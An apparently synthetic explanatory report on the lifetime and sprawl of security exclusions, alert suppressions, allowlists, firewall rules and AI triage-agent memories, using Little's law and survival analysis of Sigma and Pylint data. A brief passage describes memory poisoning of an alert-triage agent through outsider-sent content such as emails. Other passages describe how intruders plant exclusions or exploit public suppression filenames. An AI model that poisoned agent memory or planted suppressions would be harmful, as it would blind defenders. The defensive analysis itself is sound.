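# Expiry and revalidation of security exclusions, alert suppressions and agent memories

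## What are exclusions, suppressions and agent memories, and why does their lifetime matter?

Security software watches files, programs and network connections and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. Much of what it flags is harmless, so these products let users choose things to ignore. An exclusion is a setting that stops a security tool from inspecting a given file, folder, process or address. A suppression is a rule or condition that stops a detection from raising an alert in stated circumstances. An allowlist is a list of items that a tool lets through even when it would otherwise block or flag them. AI agents that sort alerts have added a new form, agent memory, which is text or records that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones.

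In this report, an "entry" is a single exclusion, suppression, allowlist item, firewall rule or memory. Its lifetime runs from when it is written until it stops having any effect. An entry's lifetime can end when a time limit runs out, when somebody deletes the entry, or when it is revoked, which means marked as no longer valid, with or without being deleted. Many entries have no planned end.

Security teams add these entries because each one slightly shortens a queue of alerts that can be too long to read. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre (the team that handles an organisation's alerts) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01 per cent of them, and another 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason.

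### One false alarm and five ways to silence it

Backup software regularly triggers false alarms because it behaves much like malware. It installs a service, reads large numbers of files and sends data over the network, as the backup vendor Magnus Box explains to its customers. Another vendor, Kaseya, gives a similar warning in *Endpoint security threat detected when installing the Unitrends Client Agent*, and attributes the detections to the high privileges that backup software needs. The vendor often cannot fix the problem alone. In *Kaspersky reports virus in B&R13*, optidk told the backup company Veeam that Kaspersky's antivirus had flagged two fresh installations, and Veeam replied that only the antivirus maker could explain or correct the result. A customer who needs working backups in the meantime has to silence the alarm locally.

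The bluntest way is an antivirus exclusion. Kaseya, for example, asks its customers to exclude the whole folder C:\PCBP from scans. In Microsoft Defender Antivirus, such an exclusion covers the files and subfolders beneath the folder and applies to scheduled scans, on-demand scans and real-time protection, according to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can add an exclusion, and by default Defender merges these local additions with the organisation's centrally deployed list. The antivirus never examines the excluded files, so there is no verdict to look up later. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches behaviour on a machine, can still raise alerts about those files, although on Linux Microsoft offers a "global" exclusion that stops those alerts too.

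A suppression acts on the alert and doesn't change the scanner. In Microsoft's Defender portal, an analyst opens the backup program's alert and sets conditions such as the file's hash (a fingerprint of its contents), name, folder or command line. The suppression applies only to alerts that meet all the conditions and arrive after it was created. The analyst then chooses whether to resolve the matching alerts or hide them. Resolved alerts stay in the queue and on the device's timeline, while hidden ones disappear from the dashboard and from the feeds to other systems. In its product for protecting user identities, Microsoft recommends this kind of tuning over exclusions, partly because people can still review the tuned alerts.

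Silencing an alert does not unblock a program, however. Microsoft says that once an analyst has created the suppression rule from an alert's page, the portal offers to add the same file to an allow list, with the file already selected. With a few clicks, the analyst can therefore go from silencing alerts to creating what Microsoft calls "a protection gap".

Anyone who can edit a detection rule can also write a suppression into it. In Sigma, a public format for detection rules, each rule is a standing query over log records, and users write an exception as a negated filter, so the rule alerts on records that match the selection but not the filter. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give the typical example of a backup process that legitimately reads a disk volume directly. They call such a condition an exclusion, but it works as a suppression because it stops the alert and leaves the log record in place.

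With an allowlist, the security team names the program itself as trusted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using the older word *whitelist*, defines it as a list of hosts or applications that are known to be benign and are approved for use. Defender's version is the "allow" indicator, which can identify a file by its hash or by the certificate used to sign it. The antivirus then neither detects nor blocks the file, and automated investigation ignores a bad verdict on it. Microsoft's *Indicator of compromise (IoC) overview* notes that no alert appears, by design, so an allow indicator leaves about as little trace as an exclusion does.

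The choice of identifier affects both safety and lifetime. Sophos' *Using exclusions safely* advises allowing a wrongly detected program by its hash, because the antivirus can then still catch a malicious file that replaces the program under the same name. But every version of a program has a different hash, so the hash item stops applying after an update and the false alarm may return. Path exclusions and certificate items still apply after an update, but a certificate item also allows anything else signed with the same certificate.

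The backup program also has to reach its server, so an administrator may write a firewall rule that allows its traffic. The rule also allows any other traffic that matches it. Whether that traffic is recorded depends on settings that are easy to overlook. Windows Firewall keeps no log until an administrator turns logging on, and Microsoft's *Configure the Windows Firewall Log* shows that logging of allowed connections must be enabled separately. Microsoft's *Configure Windows Firewall logging* recommends logging both dropped and successful connections. Even then, the log file cannot grow beyond 32 MB, and when it reaches its limit, new records replace old ones.

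The last way needs an AI triage agent, a program that uses a language model to read alerts and close those it classifies as false. A lesson is a memory entry that the agent derives from an analyst's correction and applies to similar alerts. Suppose an analyst overrules the agent and explains that the backup program reads thousands of files every night. The next alert still fires, but the agent retrieves the lesson, takes it into account and closes the alert before a person looks at it. This example is hypothetical because Microsoft's triage agent accepts lessons only about email and collaboration alerts. Analysts need at least the agent's own permissions to teach it, and the system logs all their feedback. Unlike a path exclusion, which covers only the files under that path, a lesson covers whatever the agent treats as similar, which its author cannot fully foresee.

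### Stale entries and planted entries

An entry made in good faith becomes stale when it stays in force after the reason for it has gone. Magnus Box's first suggestion for a false positive is to update the antivirus and scan again, since many clear up on their own, so an exclusion written on Monday may be pointless by Friday. The vendor also lists separate exclusions for Bitdefender's antivirus to use during installation, one of which covers any file called install.exe in any user's temporary folder. That exclusion is needed only during installation, and if nobody removes it afterwards, a malicious program with that name in that folder can escape the scans that the exclusion covers.

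MITRE's *Hide Artifacts*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an intruder can write files into folders that the antivirus already skips, without changing the tool's settings. An old exclusion can also override a newer block. When policies for a file conflict, Defender considers antivirus exclusions before block indicators, and Microsoft lists the outcome for a file with both as "Allow". If a team found a malicious file in C:\PCBP and blocked its hash, the block would have no effect while the forgotten folder exclusion remained.

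A planted entry never had an honest reason, because an attacker wrote it or caused somebody else to write it. An intruder with administrator rights can add an exclusion for the folder that holds the malware. Huntress' *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide* notes that an exclusion can be stealthier than shutting the antivirus down. An attacker without special rights could set off harmless alerts until a tired analyst suppresses them, and then carry out the real attack under the same suppression. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later decisions. An attacker may be able to do this if the agent stores notes on material that outsiders can send it, such as emails.

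A bare list of paths doesn't show whether an exclusion for C:\PCBP came from an administrator who followed Kaseya's advice or from an intruder who had read it. Finding out requires provenance, the record of where an entry came from and who or what wrote it. Stale and malicious exclusions also need different remedies. Checking whether the backup program is still in use would expose a stale exclusion, but it may miss a malicious one, because an attacker can choose a path that belongs to a program in daily use or keep triggering the entry so that it looks active.

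Both harms last only as long as the entry does, so its lifetime limits them. A stale entry creates risk for its lifetime minus the period when its reason held, while a planted entry creates risk for its whole lifetime. If the installation exclusion had a good reason for one day and stays for two years, it leaves 729 days of needless exposure, and a planted exclusion of the same age leaves 730. A 30-day lifetime reduces these to 29 and 30 days, but an intruder may need only an afternoon. If the lifetime is too short, the entry lapses while its reason still holds and the false alarm returns.

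### How many entries are in force at once

A simple formula links lifetime to the number of entries that an organisation has standing at any moment:

entries in force = entries added per week × average lifetime in weeks

This is Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, usually written L = λW. One example in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) is a wine cellar, where the average number of bottles equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time a bottle stays. This is because every bottle in the cellar counts as one item and is also accumulating time there. Little shows that the relation holds exactly over any finite period, provided that all three averages refer to that period. It doesn't require steady arrivals or any particular order of removal.

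Sprawl is the build-up of entries that happens when people add more than they remove. If a team adds 10 entries a week and each lasts two years, or 104 weeks, the total grows by 10 a week for the first two years and then levels off at 10 × 104 = 1,040. If each entry lasts 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, the total levels off at about 43. If nobody ever removes entries, the total keeps growing.

The 30-day figure assumes that nobody renews anything. If the team renews one entry in ten for the full two years and lets the rest lapse after 30 days, the average lifetime rises to about 14 weeks and the stock to about 143 entries, most of them the renewed ones. The same happens across types of item, since Little's law holds for each type separately and the totals add up. A team that adds eight hash items a week, each lasting four weeks, and two folder exclusions a week, each lasting two years, ends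 up with 32 hash items and 208 folder exclusions. Folder exclusions then make up 87 per cent of the items in force, although they are only a fifth of those added.

The formula can also estimate the average lifetime from the size of the list and the rate of additions, which is useful where entries carry no dates. If a list holds steady at 520 entries while a team adds 10 a week, the average entry lasts about a year. The count doesn't measure danger, however, because a single exclusion on a busy folder can expose more than a hundred hash items.

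A team could also shrink the stock by adding fewer entries, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why that is hard. The maintainer of a noisy detection rule could remove the harmless program that sets it off, but rarely has the authority. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes a lot of work and is often impossible, because the log may contain nothing that separates the harmless case from the hostile one. Lowering the alert's severity doesn't reduce the volume, and deleting the rule gives up its protection. An exception is precise and easy to add, and they regard it as the rational choice. Removing one later is much more work, because somebody has to find out what it was for, whether the circumstance still exists and whether anything now depends on it. Whoever faces the noise adds the exceptions, but nobody is responsible for removing them. As Little points out, when the rate of additions is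 fixed, a team can reduce the stock only by shortening the time entries stay in it.

An entry's lifetime can be limited in three ways. A time to live (TTL) is a period after which an entry lapses unless someone or something renews it. A fixed TTL runs from creation regardless of use, while a use-renewed TTL restarts each time the tool uses the entry. Revalidation means checking an entry against current evidence before relying on it again, for instance by confirming that a backup program is still installed and still carries its maker's signature. Recertification is a periodic review in which a named person confirms or removes each entry. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,040 entries would take about 87 hours.

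## How long do suppressions in detection rules and source code survive?

Suppressions in public detection rules rarely go away once they have lasted a year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked them in SigmaHQ, a public repository where practitioners from many organisations share Sigma rules, and estimated that 86.7 per cent are still in force three years after a maintainer adds them. SigmaHQ suits such a study because its version control keeps the date and text of every change. The history runs from December 2016 to April 2026 and contains 4,204 rules. Maintainers changed the detection logic of 2,355 of them, in 8,234 revisions.

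### Finding suppressions in nine years of revisions

Nothing in a Sigma rule labels a change as a suppression, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to infer it by comparing each version of a rule with the next. In every version they counted the separate conditions that the rule negates (E), the individual values listed inside those conditions (V), and the conditions that describe what the rule looks for (S). With Δ standing for the change between two versions, a revision adds a suppression when

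(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0) and ΔS ≤ 0

A revision withdraws a suppression in the mirror case, when the negated part shrinks and the rule doesn't start looking for anything more.

The count of values matters because a maintainer can narrow a rule without adding a condition. One Sigma rule detects programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added the path of taskhostw.exe to the rule's existing list of harmless programs. The one-line edit did not change the rule's structure, but the rule stopped alerting when that program read LSASS memory. Thirty-one per cent of all the additions took this form.

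The requirement on S prevents the opposite mistake, which is counting a change as a suppression when it makes the rule catch more. Maintainers sometimes make a rule watch for a new kind of event and add an exception so that the new part doesn't fire on empty records. The negated part then grows even though the rule has become broader.

To check the test, one person labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' commit messages. Of the 58 flagged revisions that the rater could decide, 48 did add a suppression, and the authors estimate that the test finds about 91 per cent of all real additions. The rater could not decide 27 of the 120 from the text alone, and no second person repeated the labelling. The commit messages give some independent support. Maintainers used words such as "false positive" or "benign" in 30.9 per cent of the messages that the authors could match to an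 addition, compared with 3.0 per cent for unrelated revisions.

By this test, maintainers added suppressions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. A few days of mass editing don't explain the imbalance, since the ratio is still 4.9 to 1 without the twenty busiest days. Of the 559 rules whose suppressions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and only 37 ended up wider. The repository grew over these years, but the net number of suppressions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. This sprawl isn't limited to new rules, since the median rule was 492 days old when it gained a suppression.

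### Why the lifetimes of removed entries mislead

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), an earlier study of the same Sigma history, examined 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and from the collection that the software company Splunk publishes. Maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56 per cent of the rules. When maintainers reversed a revision, they did so after a median of 114.5 hours (less than five days) for Sigma rules and 159.6 hours for Splunk's. The Sigma figure seems to contradict the findings above.

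Long and Evans calculated these medians by finding three consecutive versions of a rule in which the third has the same logical structure as the first, and timing how long the second lasted. Only 9.2 per cent of the revised Sigma rules contain such a reversal. The medians exclude suppressions that nobody has changed since they were written, and those removed only after an unrelated revision to the same rule.

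Many of the reversals also do not involve suppressions. One Splunk rule, which detects suspicious creation of AWS access keys, accounts for nine of them. The rule's purpose stayed the same while its maintainers switched back and forth between two names for the same field, then between two ways of writing the same comparison, and later corrected what was probably a typo.

Counting only removed suppressions can greatly understate how long suppressions last. Suppose a team has written ten suppressions. It removed three, after 2, 5 and 200 days. Five others have been in force for three years, and the remaining two for 100 days. The median lifetime of the removed suppressions is 5 days, although seven of the ten are still in force. The median would still be 5 days if the team had written a thousand more suppressions and never removed any.

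Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for timing events that have not yet happened to everyone under study, avoids this by using the entries still in force as well. It treats them as "right-censored", meaning that their lifetimes are at least as long as the time observed so far. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used, works through the removals in order of age. At each one it takes the number of entries removed at that age (d) and the number still under observation just before (n), and multiplies the surviving fractions together:

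S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all removals up to age t

For the ten entries, the calculation goes as follows.

| Age at removal | Entries under observation | Removed | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 5 days | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 200 days | 6 | 1 | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |

The two recent entries count in the first two rows but drop out before the third, because nobody yet knows whether they will reach 200 days. This gives an estimate that 67 per cent of entries survive for three years. Counting the seven entries still in force would give 70 per cent, but that treats the two recent entries as if they had already lasted three years. Leaving them out would give 5 out of 8, or 62.5 per cent, but that ignores that both lasted at least 100 days. The method assumes that recent entries will survive at the same rate as older ones.

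### What the survival figures show

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could measure a lifetime for 1,584 suppressions. Maintainers had removed 203 of them by the time the data ended, and the other 1,381 were still in force. An estimated 96.6 per cent of suppressions survive for one month, 93.3 per cent for six months, 89.9 per cent for one year and 86.7 per cent for three years. The median lifetime cannot be estimated because the surviving share never falls to half in the data.

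About half of the removals happened within six months and three quarters within a year. The published percentages imply that a suppression that has lasted one year has about a 96 per cent chance of lasting two more. The median follow-up was 1,296 days, or about three and a half years, so short follow-up doesn't explain the slow decline at the end.

The two studies also differ in how they treat quick corrections. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran dropped lifetimes of less than a day, on the grounds that they come from the steps of a single change. In Long and Evans' Sigma data, 45 per cent of the reversals took no more than 24 hours. But dropping the short lifetimes can't account for much of the difference between the studies' results. It removed at most 58 suppressions, and even if all of them had ended immediately, about 84 per cent of suppressions would still survive for three years.

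The way the study detects removals creates a more serious uncertainty. It treats a suppression as removed when the rule's counts of negated conditions and values fall back to where they stood before the suppression was added. This test can overstate or understate removals, so 86.7 per cent is better read as an estimate than as a minimum, although the authors conclude that they can only have overstated removals. If a maintainer removes a different suppression from the same rule, the counts may fall and the study may record the wrong removal. If a maintainer swaps one suppression for another in a single revision, the counts stay level and the study still counts the old one as alive. The study found 354 revisions that rewrote a rule's negated part with no net change, and at least one of them was such a swap.

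The data also omit suppressions stored outside the rules. Since August 2024, Sigma has let users write separate filter files that apply one exception to many rules, and these files may not appear in the histories.

Long and Evans also found that about 30 per cent of the revised Sigma rules alternated between broader coverage and fewer false positives. This does not necessarily mean that maintainers lift old suppressions, because they can broaden a rule by giving it more to look for and leave every suppression in place. Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to label revisions, and classed 3,289 Sigma revisions as broadening. That is more than ten times the 304 withdrawals in the later study, so lifting suppressions can explain only a small part of the broadening.

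In some rules, the list of exceptions grows with the list of things to detect. One Sigma rule looks for well-known Windows tools running under a false name, so whenever its maintainers add a tool to the watch list, they also have to add an exception for the tool's genuine file name.

### Why nobody comes back to them

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that suppressions last because they remove the reason to look at them again. Analysts reconsider a rule when it fires, and a suppression stops it from firing in exactly the cases they would need to reconsider. The rule still alerts on other things and seems healthy. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the concentration of removals in the first months, when the person who wrote the suppression still remembers it.

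They also checked whether maintainers pay more attention to suppressions where a mistake would do more harm. Some Sigma rules are the only ones in the repository that cover a particular attack technique, so if a suppression hides that technique, no other rule is there to detect it. Maintainers had removed 8 of 71 suppressions on such rules (11 per cent) and 175 of 1,268 on rules with some overlap (14 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The test gives no sign that maintainers revisit the riskier suppressions sooner, but with only eight removals in the smaller group, it could easily miss a moderate difference.

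The same could happen to a lesson in a triage agent's memory, since analysts stop seeing the alerts that the agent closes. This is only an analogy, because the Sigma study did not cover agents.

Temporary suppressions can become permanent, as they did in a rule that alerts when a program loads a Windows library for handling shadow copies, the snapshots that Windows keeps of a disk. Backup software loads this library every day, but ransomware also loads it immediately before encrypting files. Of the 27 suppressions added to the rule, 24 were still in force in April 2026, and maintainers had only changed how the other three were written.

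In October 2022 a maintainer suppressed the alert for every program under C:\Program Files. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace that folder with the exact applications they run, such as backup software. The broad suppression was still in the rule three and a half years later. Any organisation that copies the rule without making this change suppresses the alert for every program in the folder, including any installed there later.

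An attacker needs administrator rights to write to that folder, but many suppressions are easier to exploit. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 file paths and names that maintainers had put into suppressions. A program without special rights could match 64.1 per cent of them, usually just by using the right file name. Another 33.0 per cent named protected system locations. The rules are public, so an attacker can look up which names suppress alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attacks or working installations, so their study shows that these openings exist and last, but not how often anyone uses them.

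### Suppressed warnings in source code

It is hard to tell from a Sigma rule whether an old suppression still does anything, because that depends on the network where the rule runs. Source code allows a more direct check. Programmers use static analysers, which read code without running it and warn about likely bugs, security holes and breaches of style. A developer who doesn't want to act on a warning can add a comment that turns it off for a line, a function or a whole file.

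Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, studied suppression comments in ten open-source Python projects that use the analyser Pylint. They reconstructed 2,146 suppression histories from up to 1,000 consecutive commits per project. Each history runs from the commit that added the comment to the commit that deleted it, or to the end of the study period if the comment was still there.

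The number of suppressions generally rose as the projects aged. Buildbot, for example, started with none and ended with 157. When the count fell sharply, the cause was often unrelated work. In dgl, suppressions dropped from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files in one commit. Hu and colleagues read 23 commits that removed suppressions. In nine of them the removal was a side effect of a larger change, in eight the suppression had become useless, and in five the developer had fixed the underlying problem. All the useless suppressions that developers removed had already been useless in the previous version.

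Suppression lifetimes followed a pattern like Sigma's. When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so fairly soon, but other suppressions stayed for years. In yapf, which was active throughout, some suppressions from April 2015 were still present in August 2023. The researchers say suppressions often last less than a year, but they did not use survival analysis. They counted the lifetime of a suppression still in force only up to the end of the observation period, so their statement isn't comparable with Sigma's 89.9 per cent after one year.

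Hu and colleagues found that 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8 per cent) in the newest versions of the ten projects hid no warnings. They used a Pylint option that lists every warning a comment is currently hiding. Most of the other suppressions hid exactly one warning. A suppression that hides nothing has probably lost its reason, if it ever had one, so this is close to a direct count of stale suppressions. Administrators can similarly look for firewall rules that no traffic uses.

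The share of useless suppressions varies widely between projects. In yapf, 136 of 138 suppressions hid no warnings, while in kedro only 3 of 104 did. Three of the ten projects account for more than half of the useless suppressions. Another 99 are useless because Pylint's developers renamed a check and the projects kept using the old name. Without those, the overall share is still 48 per cent.

### Old suppressions that hide new problems

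A suppression that hides nothing today can hide the next warning of the same kind. Hu and colleagues compared successive versions of each file and looked for suppressions that hid more warnings in the later version than in the earlier one. An automatic search of 1,537 histories found 63 candidates, and a manual check confirmed 59, just under 4 per cent of the histories. Together these suppressions came to hide at least 184 later warnings. The true number of cases is probably higher, because comparing totals misses a new warning that appears just as an old one goes away.

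In most of the 59 cases (34), the suppression covered a whole file. In one test file, a comment on line 15 turned off a warning about access to internal parts of an object. At first it hid three warnings, all about the same attribute. Later code used a different attribute in the same way, and the comment hid 56 more warnings, the nearest 264 lines below it. The person who wrote that code may not have known the comment was there. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people introduced the suppression and the new warnings. The two edits were 231 days apart on average.

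Six of the suppressions hid nothing at some point, then began to hide new warnings. In one case, a developer left the suppressed function untouched but changed the class on which the surrounding code was built. This produced a new warning, which the old comment hid. A review of only the lines near the comment would have missed the change. A test of what a suppression hides can therefore give a different result after the next change to the code.

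Few of these suppressions concerned security. In a wider set of 46 Python projects, Hu and colleagues counted 7,357 suppressions, of which only 39 (0.5 per cent) turned off a warning about a security vulnerability. More than a third were about naming and style. Developers may well leave a naming warning suppressed for years but revisit a suppressed security warning, so the 50.8 per cent figure doesn't carry over to security alerts. In both source code and security alerts, though, a suppression that covers a whole region also covers whatever people add to that region later, as the one for C:\Program Files does.

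### What happens inside security operations centres

Public repositories can't show how organisations tune their own alerts. Companies keep their rules private because the rules reveal what they can and can't detect, and analysts often suppress alerts in the alert platform without changing any rule. These private suppressions may be removed sooner than those in Sigma, because they often cover a single server and the team that wrote them can see when it is gone. They may also last longer, because the team may have no version history to consult and no outside contributors to question an old decision.

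The closest internal data come from a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) analysed 130,000 of its network detection rules, some bought and some written in-house, and 62 million alerts. Most rules never changed, and the company deleted few outside occasional purges. Of 50 sampled updates to the company's own rules, 36 per cent made the rule more specific, which has much the same effect as a suppression. When a rule had led analysts to investigate a false positive, the median time to an update was 13 days, compared with more than 30 days for most other kinds of incident.

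The company's own rules that had raised alerts but never led to an investigation received about three times as many updates on average as rules that had stayed silent. This is consistent with Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation, since people worked on the rules whose alerts they saw. It doesn't prove the explanation, because the comparison was between whole rules and most of the silent ones had never fired.

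During a flood of alerts, analysts could manually suppress everything a rule produced, but the records did not show which of the bought rules they had suppressed. Vermeer and colleagues therefore could not count these suppressions or measure how long they lasted.

Interviews with 17 people who manage detection rules at nine organisations explain why such entries leave so little trace (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023, *Alert Alchemy*). If a bought rule is too noisy, they switch the whole rule off, because the vendor's next update would undo any edit. This is a much blunter suppression than a Sigma exception, as it gives up everything the rule could detect. Nothing in the rule's text records why it was switched off.

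Some private suppressions are deliberately very short. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) describes an operations centre where the system waits for several observations before raising an alert, then raises at most one every two minutes. Each pause ends automatically, but the setting that causes it may stay in place for years.

None of these three studies followed a suppression from creation to removal. The staff who would need that information often lack it too. The improvement that interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* most often asked for, named by six of the 17, was better documentation of the rules, including a history of past changes.

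## Why do firewall rules pile up?

Firewall rules pile up because people keep asking for new ones and hardly anybody asks for old ones to be removed. A department starts using a backup service, finds that its computers can't reach the server, and asks for a rule that allows the connection. Two years later the department changes supplier, or the person who asked for the rule leaves. Nothing has stopped working, so nobody tells the firewall administrator.

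The person who loads a firewall rule often doesn't know what it is for. *The Evolution of Network Configuration* (Kim, Benson and colleagues, 2011) studied five years of configuration changes at two American universities, Georgia Tech and Wisconsin. At Wisconsin, a department's own administrator often managed its firewall settings and passed them to the central IT staff, who checked them for consistency and loaded them.

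Deleting a rule carries a risk that adding one doesn't. Most company firewalls block any traffic that no rule allows, so if an administrator removes a rule that somebody still needs, a connection breaks and that person complains, whereas leaving an old rule in place causes no complaints. Administrators can get the blame even when they have done nothing wrong. *Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017) describes a medium-sized company whose employees blamed the firewall for connection trouble after an upgrade, although an analysis of the rules confirmed that it was working as intended. At both universities, operators put off large network changes until the summer, when they would disrupt fewer users.

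The universities' records fit this account. Over the five years, Georgia Tech's operators added 249,595 lines to their firewall configurations and deleted 118,571, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. At Wisconsin the ratio was 2.6 to 1. Both are well below the 5.4 to 1 for suppressions in Sigma rules, but the firewall ratios count lines rather than rules, and some of the deletions were only moves. In 2007, for instance, Georgia Tech copied many access rules to new firewalls and removed the originals several days later. Much of the growth also came from new equipment, since Wisconsin installed about 260 firewalls during the study.

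Around January 2008, Georgia Tech removed several subnetworks, which made hundreds of lines of access rules on its core routers obsolete, and the operators purged them. Everybody could see that change, but there is no such signal that a rule is obsolete when a single user stops needing a connection.

Diekmann's thesis follows a single firewall, which protects a research group's network at the Technical University of Munich and has about 500 direct users. The firewall had 2,784 rules in October 2013, 4,113 in September 2014, 4,814 in May 2015 and 4,946 in September 2015. Net growth slowed from about 120 rules a month between the first two snapshots to about 33 a month between the last two. The four snapshots don't show how many rules the administrators deleted, or how many of the new ones the network still needed.

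### Unused, redundant and shadowed rules

A firewall checks each packet (a small unit of network traffic) against its rules from the top down and applies the first rule that matches. Suppose a company's firewall has these three rules and blocks everything else.

| Order | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts computer | Backup server | Allow |
| 2 | Every office computer | Backup server | Allow |
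| 3 | Reception computer | Backup server | Block |

The accounts rule is redundant. Removing it would not change what the firewall allows or blocks, because the office rule would let the same traffic through. The reception rule is shadowed, because the office rule above it matches every packet it could match and takes the opposite action. The reception rule was meant to keep the reception computer away from the backups, but the firewall lets that computer in. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) calls shadowing a critical error for this reason. It also counts redundancy as an error, but only because redundant rules make the firewall do needless work.

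An unused rule is one that no traffic has matched during some measurement period. If the company uninstalls the backup program and switches the server off, all three rules will be unused. The reception rule was already unused because no packet could reach it. The accounts rule was used daily even though it was redundant.

Whether a rule is redundant or shadowed depends on its neighbours, which makes it harder to delete safely. An administrator could safely delete the accounts rule today, but if a colleague later narrows the office rule to the sales team, the accounts computer will lose its backups because the accounts rule is gone. Haerens (2021), in *On the Evolvability of the TCP-IP Based Network Firewall Rule Base*, argues that an administrator has to analyse the entire rule base to be confident of a change, so the work needed for each change, including a deletion, grows with the number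 of rules.

Haerens proposes writing rules so that no two can match the same packet, which makes their order irrelevant. Firewalls don't enforce this. It also wouldn't solve the problem of requesters leaving, since a rule that overlaps with no other can still stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

### What Wool's studies found

Companies treat their firewall rules as secrets, so researchers have rarely been able to examine many of them. The two best-known studies are by Avishai Wool, a computer scientist who co-founded a company that sells firewall analysis software. Their data are more than twenty years old.

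Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets collected in 2000 and 2001, all from Check Point firewalls, and looked for 12 errors that break well-established guidelines. One was allowing "any" service to enter the network, which almost 80 per cent of the firewalls did. To find out whether complicated firewalls have more errors, Wool defined a measure of rule complexity:

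RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

Objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to, and i is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of networks that traffic can pass between. Complexity ranged from 30 to 8,521, and the number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5. At the average complexity of 1,121, this gives about 8.5 errors out of a possible 12. Every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but some equally simple ones had six or more.

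The later study, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010), covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. Wool checked them for 36 errors that could occur on either make. Because the two makes store their rules differently, he used a new measure of complexity, FC. For Check Point, FC is the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of objects. For Cisco, it is the number of lines in the configuration file, minus 50 for standard text. The number of errors was about 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 errors at an FC of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

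Wool's conclusion that complex rule sets are too difficult for administrators to manage may be right, but the formulas don't establish it. Wool counted each type of error once, however many rules contained it, so a longer list is more likely to contain at least one example of each type even if every rule is written with the same care. The formulas also provide little evidence about old rules. In the first study the average firewall had 144 rules and 968 objects, so rules made up only about 13 per cent of its complexity, and neither study recorded how old the rules were.

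One result in the first study does relate to age. Check Point introduced safer default settings in version 4.1, which should have prevented up to five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool thinks the most likely reason is that the new defaults helped only people who wrote their rules from scratch, while rule sets carried over from the old version kept all their insecure settings. The second study found no improvement in later versions.

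Wool warned in both studies that the samples were small and not random. The rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for a firewall audit, which may have had worse firewalls than most. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to firewalls in general. The link between complexity and errors is somewhat more reliable, because it appeared in both samples.

### FireMon's figures for 2025 and 2026

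Recent figures come from FireMon, an American company that sells software for managing firewall rules. It published the first set in July 2025 and the second in a June 2026 announcement, *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks*.

| Share of firewall rules | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | 30% | 69% |
| Without an owner or documentation | 62.6% | 45% |
| Redundant or shadowed | More than 10% | 17% |

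This table isn't evidence of a trend. The 2025 figures describe new customers in large enterprises and regulated industries. FireMon mentions no such restriction in its 2026 announcement, which draws on 9.2 million policy checks. One firewall can undergo many checks, and FireMon doesn't say how many rules, firewalls or companies were involved in either year. The two sets of data may also overlap, since the 2026 checks go back to January 2025, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine.

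A different mix of customers is a more plausible explanation for the rise in the share of unused rules than a change within a fixed group of firewalls. In a fixed group with 1,000 rules, 300 of them unused, 390 of the 700 working rules would have to go out of use within eleven months for the unused share to reach 69 per cent. If none did, administrators would have to add about 1,260 rules that were never used.

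The number of unused rules also depends on the measurement period, because the same firewall will show more of them over a month than over a year. Neither FireMon nor the magazine piece states the period used.

FireMon also profits from the problem it is measuring, and both announcements promote the product that produced the data. The figures may still be accurate. They suggest that, among companies using FireMon's software, a large share of rules carry no traffic and a large share have no recorded owner or purpose, but they can't show whether either problem is growing.

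### Does an unused rule do any harm?

Unused rules are harmless if they block traffic or allow it only to a machine that no longer exists, but the second kind can become dangerous when another machine gets the old address. Suppose the company in the example gives the old backup server's address to a new payroll server. The office rule now lets every office computer reach the payroll server, although nobody has changed the firewall. Old code suppressions can begin to hide new warnings in the same way.

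An allow rule can also be dangerous while the machine behind it is still running. Haerens notes that intruders often break into one computer inside a company and then move to others. A rule that no employee has used for a year still lets such an intruder through.

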